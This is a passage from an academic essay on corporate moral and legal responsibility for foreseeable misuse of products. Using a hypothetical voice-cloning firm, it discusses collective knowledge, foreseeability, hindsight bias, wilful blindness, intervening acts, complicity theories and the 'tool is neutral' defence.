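The individual directors are harder to excuse than they look from the table. Assuming they talked before voting, B has heard both colleagues say that misuse would be grave, and C has heard both say that it is likely. Each is in the minority on the question that decides their vote, and a careful director would want to know why. If B and C ignored the disagreement, we can fault them without supposing that the board has a mind. If they discussed it fully and remained honestly and reasonably unconvinced, List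 could still hold the company responsible, whereas Velasquez would have to say that nobody is to blame.

The puzzle doesn't arise under the intent standard, because neither the directors nor the board aimed at any theft. It matters less than one might expect under the foreseeability standard, which depends on what the company *should* have foreseen. A board where two of three directors think misuse likely, and two of three think it grave, had every opportunity to see the danger.

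### Adding up what employees know

In a large company, evidence that a product is being misused may be spread among people who never meet. The voice-cloning firm's support desk has complaints about stolen savings. An engineer knows that anyone can clone a voice by ticking a box. Someone in sales has noticed customers who clone a dozen strangers' voices in a week and then cancel. None of them knows that the firm is supplying thieves at a steady rate, but the firm could quickly work it out by combining what they know.

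The best-known legal attempt to deal with this is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a First Circuit appeal over a bank's failure to report cash transactions. The court approved the trial judge's instruction to the jury that if employee A knows one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, then "the bank knows them all". According to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article on corporate criminal liability, the court also faced the complaint that this made a bank criminally liable for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network".

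That complaint describes the problem fairly. A company whose employees never share what they know is badly organized, and calling this "knowledge" makes it sound worse than it is. Diamantis's *Functional Corporate Knowledge* also objects that corporate law treats knowledge like any other mental state and applies one doctrine to every company, although what knowledge involves varies with a company's size and industry. But a defender of the foreseeability standard doesn't need to call it knowledge, because a company that negligently fails to put its own warnings together should have foreseen what they would have revealed.

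Courts have been much less willing to establish a company's intent by combining what different employees knew. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, find that American courts have generally refused to infer guilty intent from separate pieces of knowledge that employees held innocently. Even the Bank of New England's conviction seems to have rested on one head teller, who knew that a transaction was reportable and chose not to report it because the customer was "a good customer".

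One example from Nyquist and colleagues involves downstream misuse. Prosecutors accused the delivery company FedEx of conspiring with online pharmacies that shipped drugs on illegal prescriptions. FedEx objected that the grand jury's instructions allowed a "collective" guilty mind. Judging by its answer, the government seems to have read the instructions as allowing collective knowledge but not collective intent. The prosecutors dropped the case in 2016, after the trial had begun. Nyquist and colleagues also report that in 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, said the department did not want to hold companies liable for diffuse knowledge, though he said there might be exceptions.

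An English judge took a similar approach to fraud in May 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Commercial Court Decision Confirms Corporate Dishonesty Cannot Be Assembled* (2026), the buyer of a business alleged that the sellers had lied in their warranties. The court held that the buyer had to identify one person who knew the relevant facts, understood that they mattered to the warranty, and knew the warranty was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This seems right for dishonesty, because lying means saying what you believe to be false, and combining what two people each know doesn't show that either of them believed the statement was false.

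The High Court of Australia took a different approach in a 2024 case about Productivity Partners, a company that ran a training college. To increase its income, the college had removed two checks that protected students against exploitation, including by recruiters who signed up people unsuited to its courses. As Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* explains, the judges unanimously found that the college had acted unconscionably and that its chief executive was liable as an accessory. Some of them adopted the legal scholar Elise Bant's idea of "systems intentionality", which she describes in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) as the view that companies show their states of mind through their systems, policies and practices. On this view, a court can examine what the company set itself up to do without having to find a guilty individual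 at the top. In *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (2024), Bant welcomed the ruling because prosecutors had rarely been able to find such a person. Ben Chester Cheong, who has compared English and Australian law, thinks English law still lacks a stable way of handling fault that is spread across an organization.

The systems approach helps when a company's records contain no admission of intent. If the voice-cloning firm had a working consent check and removed it because it put customers off, the change itself shows that the firm ranked sign-ups above the victims' savings, whoever proposed it. The approach is less useful for establishing purpose. The college earned fees from the students its checks would have screened out, so exploiting them was close to being part of its business. The voice-cloning firm, however, gets almost nothing from 40 subscriptions out of 2 million, so its system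 is much better evidence that it was indifferent to the thefts than that it wanted them.

### A kind of misuse, a rate, and a particular act

"The firm could have foreseen this" can mean at least three things. The managers might foresee a *kind* of misuse, such as criminals cloning voices to impersonate relatives. They might foresee a *rate*, such as 40 thefts a year among 2 million customers. Or they might foresee a *particular act*, such as that a certain customer is about to rob a certain woman in California.

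A critic can make almost any misuse foreseeable by describing it broadly, since anyone can predict that somebody will do something bad with a popular product. The company's lawyers can then make the same misuse unforeseeable by adding details nobody could have predicted, such as the victim, time and script of a scam call. Foreseeability therefore can't settle the dispute if each side chooses its own description.

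Two British cases from the 1960s show that whether a harm counts as foreseeable can depend on how it is described. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable and that it didn't matter how they came about. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a bath of molten liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover instead reacted chemically with the liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal held that the eruption was unforeseeable. If both accidents had been described as "burns from a known hot thing", or both as "a freak explosion",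 the results would have matched.

A better way to choose the description is to look at the precaution the critic says was missing. A consent check works against any customer who clones a voice without permission, and the managers don't need to know who that customer will be or what he has planned. So the relevant question is whether they could foresee unauthorized cloning for harmful ends. Managers who had thought only about fake kidnappings can't use surprise as an excuse if a thief uses a cloned voice to get past a bank's telephone security, since the same check would have helped against both. If a customer used the software in an entirely different way, such as playing synthetic speech at a pitch that disables hearing aids, the check wouldn't help, so their failure to install it would be irrelevant.

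Each level of foresight therefore supports a different demand. Knowing the kind of misuse is a reason to design against it. Knowing the rate, which managers usually learn only after the launch, lets them judge how much the precaution is worth. Knowing about a particular act, perhaps because a victim has sent in the thief's account name, is a reason to close that account immediately. A company accused of lacking safeguards doesn't answer the complaint by saying it couldn't have known what this customer would do, because the complaint is that it failed to guard against a kind of misuse it could foresee.

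### Why people fail to foresee

The American sociologist Robert Merton's classic paper "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936) gives five reasons why actions have results that nobody expected.

The first reason Merton gave for unanticipated consequences is ignorance. Some of it is unavoidable, but learning more takes time and energy, so people also have to decide how much ignorance to accept. The second is error, especially the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again when circumstances have changed. He called the third the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants the intended result so much that he doesn't consider what else will follow. The fourth is basic values. People who feel that their values require an act may think its consequences are irrelevant. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which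 produced the wealth that undermined it. The fifth is that a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. He suggested that Marx's forecast of growing misery had spurred workers to organize, which helped to slow the developments Marx expected.

Merton meant his sources of surprise as explanations, but some excuse a company better than others. A firm has a good excuse if it could not reasonably have learned of a risk, and hardly any if it was so eager to launch that nobody asked about fraud. Habit falls somewhere in between. A company that had sold ordinary audio software for 20 years without trouble might understandably assume in the first month that voice cloning would be the same, but it would be negligent to still assume so by the third year.

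Merton wrote "unanticipated", and later writers mostly replaced it with "unintended". In "Unintended but not unanticipated consequences" (2015), the political scientist Frank de Zwart argued that treating the two words as synonyms hides results that people expect but don't want. The 40 thefts that the managers expect next year are an example. Nassim Parvin and Anne Pollock went further in "Unintended by Design" (2020), arguing that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical objections to technology. When a company says that fraud was an unintended consequence of its product, that may well be true, but listeners are likely to also hear a claim that no one could have foreseen the fraud, which the company hasn't made and might not be able to defend.

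### Is it fair to blame people for what they didn't notice?

Several philosophers think it is unfair to blame managers who never thought about misuse, even if they should have, and their argument is harder to answer than it looks.

Gideon Rosen developed this argument in "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003) and "Skepticism about Moral Responsibility" (2004), and Michael Zimmerman had made a similar case in "Moral Responsibility and Ignorance" (1997). Suppose a manager launches software with no idea that thieves will use it. If he had been right to think it harmless, the launch would have been fine, so he is to blame for it only if he is to blame for his ignorance. He is to blame for his ignorance only if it came from some earlier failing, such as not ordering a safety review. But perhaps it had never occurred to him that he ought to order one. Then we have to ask whether he was to blame for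 that ignorance too, and so on. The chain stops only when we reach a moment when somebody did something he knew at the time was wrong. Rosen thinks we can seldom be confident that there was such a moment, or therefore that anyone deserves blame.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan reach a similar conclusion about criminal law in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). They think people deserve punishment for risks they knowingly impose, and that negligence is not culpable at all. They discuss parents who leave a small child in the bath while they see to their dinner guests. The parents mean to go back but forget, and the child drowns. They did not choose to take the risk at any point while the danger grew, and people can't decide to attend to something they have forgotten.

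In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher rejects the "searchlight view", on which people are responsible only for what they are aware of. In his best-known example, a woman called Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets caught up in a muddle there and forgets the dog for hours. Most of us blame her, even though she loves the dog and didn't decide to neglect it. Sher's explanation is that she fell below a standard that applied to her, and that her own habits, cares and ways of thinking caused her to do so.

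William FitzPatrick answered Rosen more directly in "Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance" (2008). He argues that the chain can end in the voluntary exercise of vices such as arrogance, laziness or contempt, rather than in a knowing wrong, provided we could reasonably have expected the person to do better. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sees nothing wrong with how he does business. Potter has had every chance to find out what his methods do to people but has never cared to.

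In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas discusses research that could help someone make a weapon. "To not think about plausible unintended effects is to be negligent", she writes, and to notice such effects and do nothing is reckless. She holds that the person who releases a virus is the most to blame, because intentions matter, but that the scientists whose work made it possible may also be blameworthy, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee. She asserts the duty to think ahead more than she argues for it, so a follower of Rosen would ask whether a scientist is to blame if that duty never occurred to them.

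Rosen's argument has some force for individuals, since it would be harsh to condemn a lone programmer for a single lapse of attention. It has much less force for companies. A company can give someone the job of remembering, and launching a product takes months of meetings in which anybody could have asked how others might misuse it. The knowing choice that Rosen finds so elusive is also easier to find in a company, where someone may have cut a budget line or cancelled a review to save a fortnight. Where there was no such choice, Sher's idea carries over surprisingly well, because a company's routines are its make-up. If a firm reviews every release for bugs and never for fraud, its failure to notice fraud is a result of those routines.

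People can also be aware of their own ignorance. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, considers self-driving cars and other machines that do things their makers did not foresee. She traces responsibility back to the people who decided to hand a task over to the machine. Following Scanlon, she separates whether a harm is attributable to them from whether they are to blame for it. She says they are plainly to blame if they were negligent, and also if the machine's purpose never justified the risk. Her argument concerns machines rather than malicious customers, but a manager who releases a product without knowing what people will do with it is often well aware that he doesn't know. In that case he is knowingly taking a risk, and Rosen's chain ends at his decision to release the product.

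### The reward for not looking

If we accepted Rosen's doubts and blamed companies only for what they actually knew, companies would have a reason not to look for misuse. Suppose two voice-cloning firms have the same software, and thieves use each firm's product in 40 thefts a year. The first firm spends $300,000 a year on staff who read complaints and trace suspicious accounts. The second has no address for complaints. Only the first firm knows about its thefts, so only the first could be blamed for them, and its lawyers would be right to advise it to close the department that finds them.

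The law has traditionally treated wilful blindness as knowledge. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. The US Supreme Court set a slightly stricter test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), where a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to confirm that its product infringed no patents, without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and also takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

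Unlike an individual, a company can keep itself ignorant by making sure that the people who receive warnings never talk to the people who make decisions. Nyquist and colleagues report that American courts have doubts about collective knowledge but are reluctant to let a company protect itself by deliberately dividing knowledge among its employees. Nyquist and colleagues advise their readers, mostly companies' lawyers, to avoid even appearing to do this.

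However, wilful blindness only covers firms that already suspect something. The doctrine applies if the second firm closed its complaints address after a run of angry letters, but not if it never had one because nobody imagined there would be complaints. In that case, only a negligence standard can hold the firm responsible. This is the strongest practical argument for the words "should have foreseen". Under that wording, the firm is responsible for thefts it would have discovered with reasonable effort, so it gains no advantage from not receiving complaints.

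A firm that avoids investigating may still gain a little. Investigating leaves a record that critics can quote, as they did with Facebook's internal research, while critics of a firm that never investigated can only argue about what it would have found. Most people also think it worse to knowingly allow a harm than to overlook it, so a firm that investigates and then does too little will seem worse than one that neither investigated nor acted. To remove this advantage, we would have to judge a serious failure to investigate about as harshly as a failure to act on what was found, and give firms real credit for investigating.

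A company can have a legitimate reason not to monitor how people use its product. If it offers encrypted calls, it can't listen to them, and its customers have good reasons to want that privacy. Similarly, we would be right to object if a bookshop kept a file on every customer's reading, even though the files might occasionally help catch a poisoner. A company is culpable for its ignorance when it has a poor reason for not looking. Avoiding reading everyone's private messages is a much better reason than avoiding having to act on what it finds.

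### Judging after the event

The question of what a company should have foreseen nearly always comes up after the harm has happened, and psychologists have strong evidence that people answer it badly.

Baruch Fischhoff's "Hindsight ≠ Foresight" (1975) is the founding study of hindsight bias. He gave students in Israel a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only this background. He also told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened. Students who read only the background gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students told that the Gurkhas had won. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without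 knowing the outcome, and their estimates for that outcome were still too high. They mostly didn't notice that being told the outcome had affected them.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski applied this to negligence in "Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante" (1995). They asked one group to imagine an administrative hearing on whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood on a riverside property. Only 24% thought the risk high enough to justify it. A second group saw matching evidence as jurors in a trial, after the city had not taken the precaution and the flood had come, and 57% of them found the city negligent. A third group of jurors also received a jury instruction that warned them about hindsight and told them to think of other ways things might have turned out. Their verdicts did not differ significantly from the second group's.

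The most serious empirical objection to the foreseeability standard is that jurors, journalists and the public may be unable to help seeing a risk as obvious once the harm has happened. If so, in practice a company that took reasonable care and was unlucky will often be blamed anyway, and we drift towards blaming companies for every bad result.

The objection has limits. Kamin and Rachlinski's two groups differed in their task as well as in what they knew. The first group planned a city's spending while the jurors judged somebody else's conduct, and people may apply different standards to the two tasks. The average effect is also smaller than these two studies suggest. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies in 2004 and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to moderate.

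It is also rational to revise a risk estimate somewhat after the event. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that a product had a 5% or a 50% chance of serious misuse in its first year. Her overall estimate is 27.5%. If serious misuse then occurs, the higher figure becomes ten times as probable as the lower one, and she should raise her estimate to about 46%, because the misuse is evidence of how dangerous the product was. But she would be wrong to blame the company for ignoring a 46% risk when a sensible person at the time would have put it at 27.5%.

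Hindsight bias is most dangerous when a company faces blame for a single terrible misuse of a kind nobody had seen before. It hardly affects judgments of the voice-cloning firm in its sixth year, because anyone could predict about 40 thefts after about 40 complaints in each of the last five years. Using the intent standard instead would not avoid the problem, since people also have to infer intentions after the event, and the Knobe effect suggests that a bad result makes them more willing to find intent.

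Since warnings to jurors don't work well, most of the proposed remedies change what the people judging see or when they decide. One is to hide the outcome from them. A panel could read the company's files up to the launch date, mixed in with files from comparable launches that went well, and say which precautions it would have demanded. Some legal scholars have suggested splitting trials in a similar way, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careful before they hear what happened. This is difficult in a notorious case, and jurors can usually guess from the fact that there is a trial that some harm occurred.

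Another remedy is to rely on what people wrote down at the time. An engineer's warning before a launch is much better evidence of what the managers could foresee than an expert's opinion three years later. American courts already exclude one misleading kind of later evidence. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't prove negligence by showing that the defendant fixed the problem afterwards. But if only written warnings count, companies will learn not to write them, so they also need to be required to assess the risks and keep the results.

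Rachlinski argued in 1998 that courts cannot cure hindsight bias and often do better to work around it, for example by judging conduct against customs or rules that already existed. A regulator could now require voice-cloning firms to verify consent, and anyone could later check whether a firm had done so without having to guess how foreseeable the harm had seemed beforehand. The regulator could also inspect firms whose products have not yet been used for theft, and fault those that fail to verify consent.

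## Does the user's own choice take the blame off the company?

A company that knew about the misuse of its product can still argue that the user is responsible for the harm, because he was an adult who understood what he was doing and chose to do it. If this argument works, it defeats the foreseeability standard no matter how much the company foresaw, because in every version of the voice-cloning case a thief chose to use the product against the victim.

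### Free, deliberate and informed acts

The classic statement of the argument is in *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They imagined a man who throws a lighted cigarette into dry bracken. He caused the forest fire if a breeze carries the flames into the forest, but if the flames are dying out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. Hart and Honoré held that the causal chain is generally broken by a "free, deliberate, and informed" act of someone who exploits the situation and isn't working with the first person.

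The thief fits this description because nobody forced him, he planned the call, and he knew whose savings he was taking. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) examines the views of the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who went further and held that only "the final wielder of human autonomy in the matter" is responsible, together with any accomplices. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, a man had handed a syringe of heroin to a drug user, who injected himself and died. In 2007 the House of Lords, relying on Hart and Honoré's book and an article by Williams, held that the supplier had not caused the death because the user chose to inject.

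Honoré later gave a reason for the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation in the Law* (2005). A student who passes an exam could not have done it without parents, teachers, a doctor and whoever paid the grant. If the pass were equally the achievement of all these people, it would not be the student's in particular, and people would lose their sense of which successes and failures are their own.

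Without such a rule, people would also have to organize their lives around other people's vices. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, describe a woman who meets a date at a bar in her small town that her violently jealous former boyfriend sometimes visits. The former boyfriend turns up and beats the date. She could have foreseen this, but hardly anyone would say she owes her date compensation. Most people seem to share Hart and Honoré's instinct. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, reviews psychology experiments and finds good support for the idea that people pick out free choices as causes. But the experiments concern how people choose causes, and a person can deserve blame for a harm we would not normally say he caused.

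### The principle of the intervening action

The philosopher Alan Gewirth turned the idea into a moral principle in "Are There Any Absolute Rights?" (1981). In his example, terrorists threaten to destroy a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse and will not be responsible for the deaths if the terrorists carry out their threat. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) explains that Gewirth considered and rejected the defence that Abrams does not intend those deaths. He relied instead on the "principle of the intervening action". If A's conduct leads to a harm only through the later act of B, who knows the circumstances and causes the harm intentionally or recklessly, A's moral responsibility for it "is removed".

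Gewirth's real-life example was Martin Luther King, whose critics told him he was responsible for the riots and deaths that followed his civil rights marches. Gewirth answered that the people who attacked the marchers were responsible, and this is surely right.

However, the principle is too strong. According to class notes from Pomona College, it applies to every action, including those where nobody's rights are at stake. If the terrorists only wanted Abrams to shave off his beard and he refused out of vanity, Gewirth's principle would still free him of all responsibility for the destruction of the city. Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, raises the same doubt about trivial demands. In the voice-cloning case, the managers who take a tenth of every theft also do their harm through thieves who know what they are doing, so on Gewirth's wording they are not responsible either, and nor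 is a woman who hires a contract killer.

King and Abrams seem innocent because they had excellent reasons for what they did. King was exercising a right, and Abrams was refusing to commit an atrocity. A firm that leaves out a cheap consent check to save a month has no such reason.

### When the later wrong was the risk all along

In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a customer's house left it unlocked when he went to fetch more wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole from it. Although the thief's act was free, deliberate and informed, the English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because he had a duty to take reasonable care to keep thieves out.

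A user's decision to clone a voice without permission can't excuse the firm for leaving out a consent check, because the check exists to stop people who make that decision. Similarly, we lock doors because some people choose to steal. If their choice always excused whoever left a door unlocked, nobody could ever be at fault for failing to lock one.

This doesn't mean that the decorator stole anything. In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998), the House of Lords held that what counts as the cause of a loss depends on the rule under which we are holding someone responsible. Lord Hoffmann imagined a man who forgets to take the radio out of his car, and a thief who breaks in and steals it. At the thief's trial, the thief caused the loss. But the man's wife, irritated because this is the third time in a year, may properly say that it was her husband's fault.

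Hart and Honoré could accept nearly all of this. They distinguished causing a harm from giving someone else the opportunity to do it, and Honoré's encyclopedia entry lists providing opportunities among the recognized grounds of responsibility. On their view, the voice-cloning firm may not have caused the thefts, but it can still be to blame for making them easy.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought they had drawn the causal line in the wrong place as well. He proposed that the more we could expect a later act, the less it breaks the chain, whether or not the act was voluntary. *Novus Actus and Beyond* tests this on *Wallace*, an English case in which a woman poured acid over a sleeping former lover. After months in a coma and with no hope of improvement, he asked Belgian doctors to end his life, and they did so once they had confirmed that his decision was voluntary and well considered.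 His choice met Hart and Honoré's description almost perfectly, but it seems perverse to say that it had nothing to do with the woman who drove him to it. The Court of Appeal let a jury decide whether she had murdered him. (The jury convicted her of a lesser offence.)

Feinberg also considered how strongly the first person pushed the second to act. On this point the firm is less to blame than the acid attacker, because it gave the thieves no motive to steal. The decision to steal was still their own, but it was entirely predictable. About 40 customers had done the same thing every year, so the firm cannot use surprise as an excuse.

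### What tort law does with a foreseeable crime

Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, has a rule for cases like the unlocked door. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential American summary quoted in vLex's *Johnston v. Harris*, a third person's crime relieves a careless defendant of liability unless the defendant realized, or should have realized, that his conduct was likely to give someone the opportunity for such a crime. If the likelihood of the crime is what made the conduct careless, the crime does not relieve the defendant of liability.

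Courts in New York have applied this rule often. In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), student employees stole chemicals from a school laboratory, and a child who found them was burned. According to LexPlug, the school had left the laboratory unlocked and could have stored the chemicals safely at little cost. The theft was intentional, but it was what the school should have guarded against. The New York Appellate Digest (2023) reports the same reasoning in a case where intruders entered a building with broken door locks and harmed residents.

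The rule has limits. In another New York decision, *Tennant v Lascelle*, the court repeated that an intervening crime will "generally sever" the first wrongdoer's liability. Foreseeability preserves that liability mainly when the defendant already had a duty to guard against the crime, so much of the argument is about whether that duty existed.

In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), the England and Wales Court of Appeal held that a council did not have to pay for damage done by squatters. The council had broken a water main while digging up a road, which undermined a house. The tenant left, the owner put her furniture in storage, and squatters moved in and did nearly £30,000 of damage. The trial judge thought squatting had been foreseeable but not likely. Lord Denning said it was the owner's job to keep squatters out.

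Workmen should take care around water mains to prevent floods and subsidence, not to deter squatters, so the squatters' damage fell outside the risk that made the council's work careless. Honoré gives a harder example, in which someone wrongly blocks a path and forces a walker onto a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker slips and falls in, the person who blocked the path is responsible, but if a passer-by throws him in, most of us would blame the passer-by. Keeping the path clear would have prevented either outcome, so we have to ask what the precaution was for as well as whether it would have worked. A consent check is meant to prevent unauthorized cloning, which is what the thief did. As for Lord Denning's question, the firm can install a check in the voice-cloning software, but the victims can't.

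Goldberg and Zipursky warn that courts have been reluctant to extend this reasoning to people who merely sell things. They criticize the *Restatement (Third)* for treating carelessly enabling a crime as ordinary negligence, and they give many examples of judges refusing to treat it that way. A federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertilizer maker after terrorists used its product in a bomb. Courts have also refused to hold phone makers liable for distracted driving. Most courts will hold a person liable for lending a car to an incompetent driver but not for selling him one, because a seller gives up control of the car.

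These decisions are some evidence that holding every seller responsible would go too far. But Goldberg and Zipursky explicitly treat the moral duty not to enable other people's wrongs as a separate question. The point about control may also favour the critics of a software company, because the voice-cloning firm runs a service and can close a customer's account, while a car dealer can do little about a car after selling it.

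### What it takes to be an accomplice

Even Glanville Williams made an exception for accomplices, so a critic could concede that the thief alone caused the loss and still accuse the firm of complicity. Philosophers disagree about what complicity requires, and the disagreement matters most for the firm that expects 40 thefts and changes nothing.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are complicit in a joint act when they intend to take part in it. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm, but each crew member intended to do his part in a joint attack, and Kutz holds him accountable for what they did together. On this view, the managers who take a cut are complicit because the thefts are a joint venture from which they expect a share, while the managers who merely expect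 thefts are not complicit because they haven't joined the venture. Kutz's theory explains very well why making only a small contribution doesn't excuse a participant, but he didn't design it for a supplier who has no part in the plan.

John Gardner took nearly the opposite view in "Complicity and Causality" (2007). He argued that a person can participate in another's wrong only by causally contributing to it. An accomplice differs from the main wrongdoer because he contributes through the wrongdoer's act. Gardner therefore has to reject the idea that a free choice stops earlier acts from counting as causes of what follows. On his view, the firm that expects thefts could be an accomplice if its software contributed to them, although a causal contribution alone would not show that the firm was at fault. If a thief used the software to clone a voice but the victim hung up, and the thief then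 robbed her by another method, the firm contributed nothing to the theft.

The criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish agreed with Hart and Honoré that we don't normally cause other people's free acts. He thought this was why the law needs a separate doctrine of complicity, which traditionally covers people who intend to help, though American courts still disagree about whether knowledge is enough for aiding and abetting. In "Reckless Complicity" (1997), he asked whether the doctrine should also cover people who help recklessly. Suppose a shopkeeper sells petrol to a man who is muttering about burning down his neighbour's house. If the shopkeeper had recklessly started the fire himself, his hope that the house would survive would not excuse him. It is hard to see why taking the same risk through a customer should clear him of all blame. But if reckless help were a crime, ordinary shopkeepers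 might have to study their customers' moods and turn away anyone who seemed odd. That is a good reason to be cautious about criminal punishment, but it is a weaker objection to moral blame, and weaker still when the precaution is a consent check that treats all customers alike.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. One of their main cases is the refugee camps that filled after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Aid agencies knew that some of the killers controlled the camps and lived off the food, but thousands of innocent people would have died without it. Lepora and Goodin think that someone can be complicit if he knew, or should have known, that he was contributing to a wrong, even if he did not share the wrongdoer's purpose. They express the blame that he deserves, before we consider whether he had a good enough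 justification, as

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

Here R is how responsible he was for his own act, which depends on how voluntary it was and what he knew. B is how bad the main wrong was, C is how much he contributed, and S is how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. C depends partly on centrality, meaning how essential the help was. Nobody can measure these things precisely, but the structure is useful. For the managers who only expect the thefts, S is zero, so the second part of the sum is zero too. The first part remains, because they know about a serious wrong and contribute to it. The managers who take a cut are to blame under both parts.

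| Version of the firm | Kutz | Gardner | Kadish | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a cut of each theft | Complicit | Complicit if it contributed | Complicit | Complicit, and most to blame |
| Expects 40 thefts and changes nothing | Not complicit | Can be complicit if it contributed | Disputed | Complicit to a lesser degree |
| Hears the warning and launches anyway | Not complicit | Can be complicit if it contributed | The hard case | Complicit to a lesser degree |
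| Never considers the risk | Not complicit | Needs a separate argument about fault | Not complicit | Complicit only if it should have known |

On Lepora and Goodin's account, a firm that takes reasonable care might still be slightly complicit, because it knowingly contributes to the few thefts that remain. But like a well-run aid agency, it can justify what it does.

Lepora and Goodin's account fits downstream misuse best, because it allows an indifferent supplier to be something between a partner in the crime and an uninvolved party. On Kutz's account the firm isn't an accomplice, but it may still be to blame for failing to prevent the thefts when it had a duty to. Jeffrey Howard relies on both complicity and a duty of this kind to argue that social media platforms must moderate content.

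### "The tool is neutral"

After a video of agile robots alarmed many viewers, Marc Raibert of the robotics company Boston Dynamics said, "If there's a scary part, it's just that people are scary." In *A Tech Blame Game*, Ware (2018) thinks this attitude is naive or wilfully ignorant when dangerous uses are easy to foresee. The attitude is common. *When AI Moves Downstream*, by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, discusses interviews that David Gray Widder and colleagues held with developers of open-source software for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of real people. Some developers said that the software was only a tool and that the ethics of any use were up to the user.

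The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this position in an essay whose title begins "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). He argued that only people have values. In his view, we can examine every part of a gun or a bridge without finding a value in it, and the values we attribute to an object are those of the people who made or used it.

The usual opponent is Langdon Winner. His 1980 paper "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" describes low bridges over the Long Island parkways, which the planner Robert Moses was said to have built so that buses could not pass under them. This would have made it hard for poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by bus, to reach the beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later objected that the rules already banned buses from the parkways, so the bridges may have excluded nobody. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes gave a less contested example in 2014. They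 argued that a sea dike embodies the value of safety because engineers designed it to protect people and it does so when it works properly.

David Morrow's argument, also from 2014, bears more directly on misuse. Technologies change how hard things are to do, and people respond to that. Before voice cloning, a thief who wanted to sound like a victim's daughter needed a gifted mimic. With the firm's software, he needs a recording and has to tick a box. The thief's values haven't changed, but he can now act on them more easily, and a consent check would make it harder again.

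Even if Pitt is right that objects have no values, that does little to excuse the company. A man who hands a loaded pistol to a furious drunk has done something wrong. Critics of the voice-cloning firm likewise blame its managers' decision to sell the software without a check. Pitt's own view directs attention to the people who made the object as well as those who used it.

The neutrality defence is partly right, because the makers of some products can foresee very little about what users will do. Grodzinsky and colleagues contrast a compiler, which turns programmers' code into something a computer can run, with software that matches DNA samples. They would hold the compiler's developers responsible for little of what others do with it, because it is a general tool far removed from any particular use. They would hold the DNA software's developers responsible for more, because it has a special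 purpose and handles sensitive data. Voice-cloning software also has a special purpose and handles sensitive data.

The defence is weakest for products that make some of the choices themselves. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, compare traditional hacking tools, which run predefined scripts for a trained operator, with AI agents that work out an attack on their own. Responsibility was fairly clear with the older tools, but an agent may do things the user neither chose nor expected. Hart and Honoré's argument applies only when the user's choice is informed, and a user who doesn't know what the agent will do has not made an informed choice to cause the resulting harm.

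### "Someone else would supply it"

The developers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed also thought their own work hardly mattered, because similar software would exist without them. Bernard Williams explored this excuse in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). In his example, George, a chemist with a young family, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the research will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the man who gets the job will pursue it with much more zeal.

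A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, seems to have to tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility each of us has for what *we* do. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and he would lose his integrity if he dropped it whenever other people's plans made that the efficient choice.

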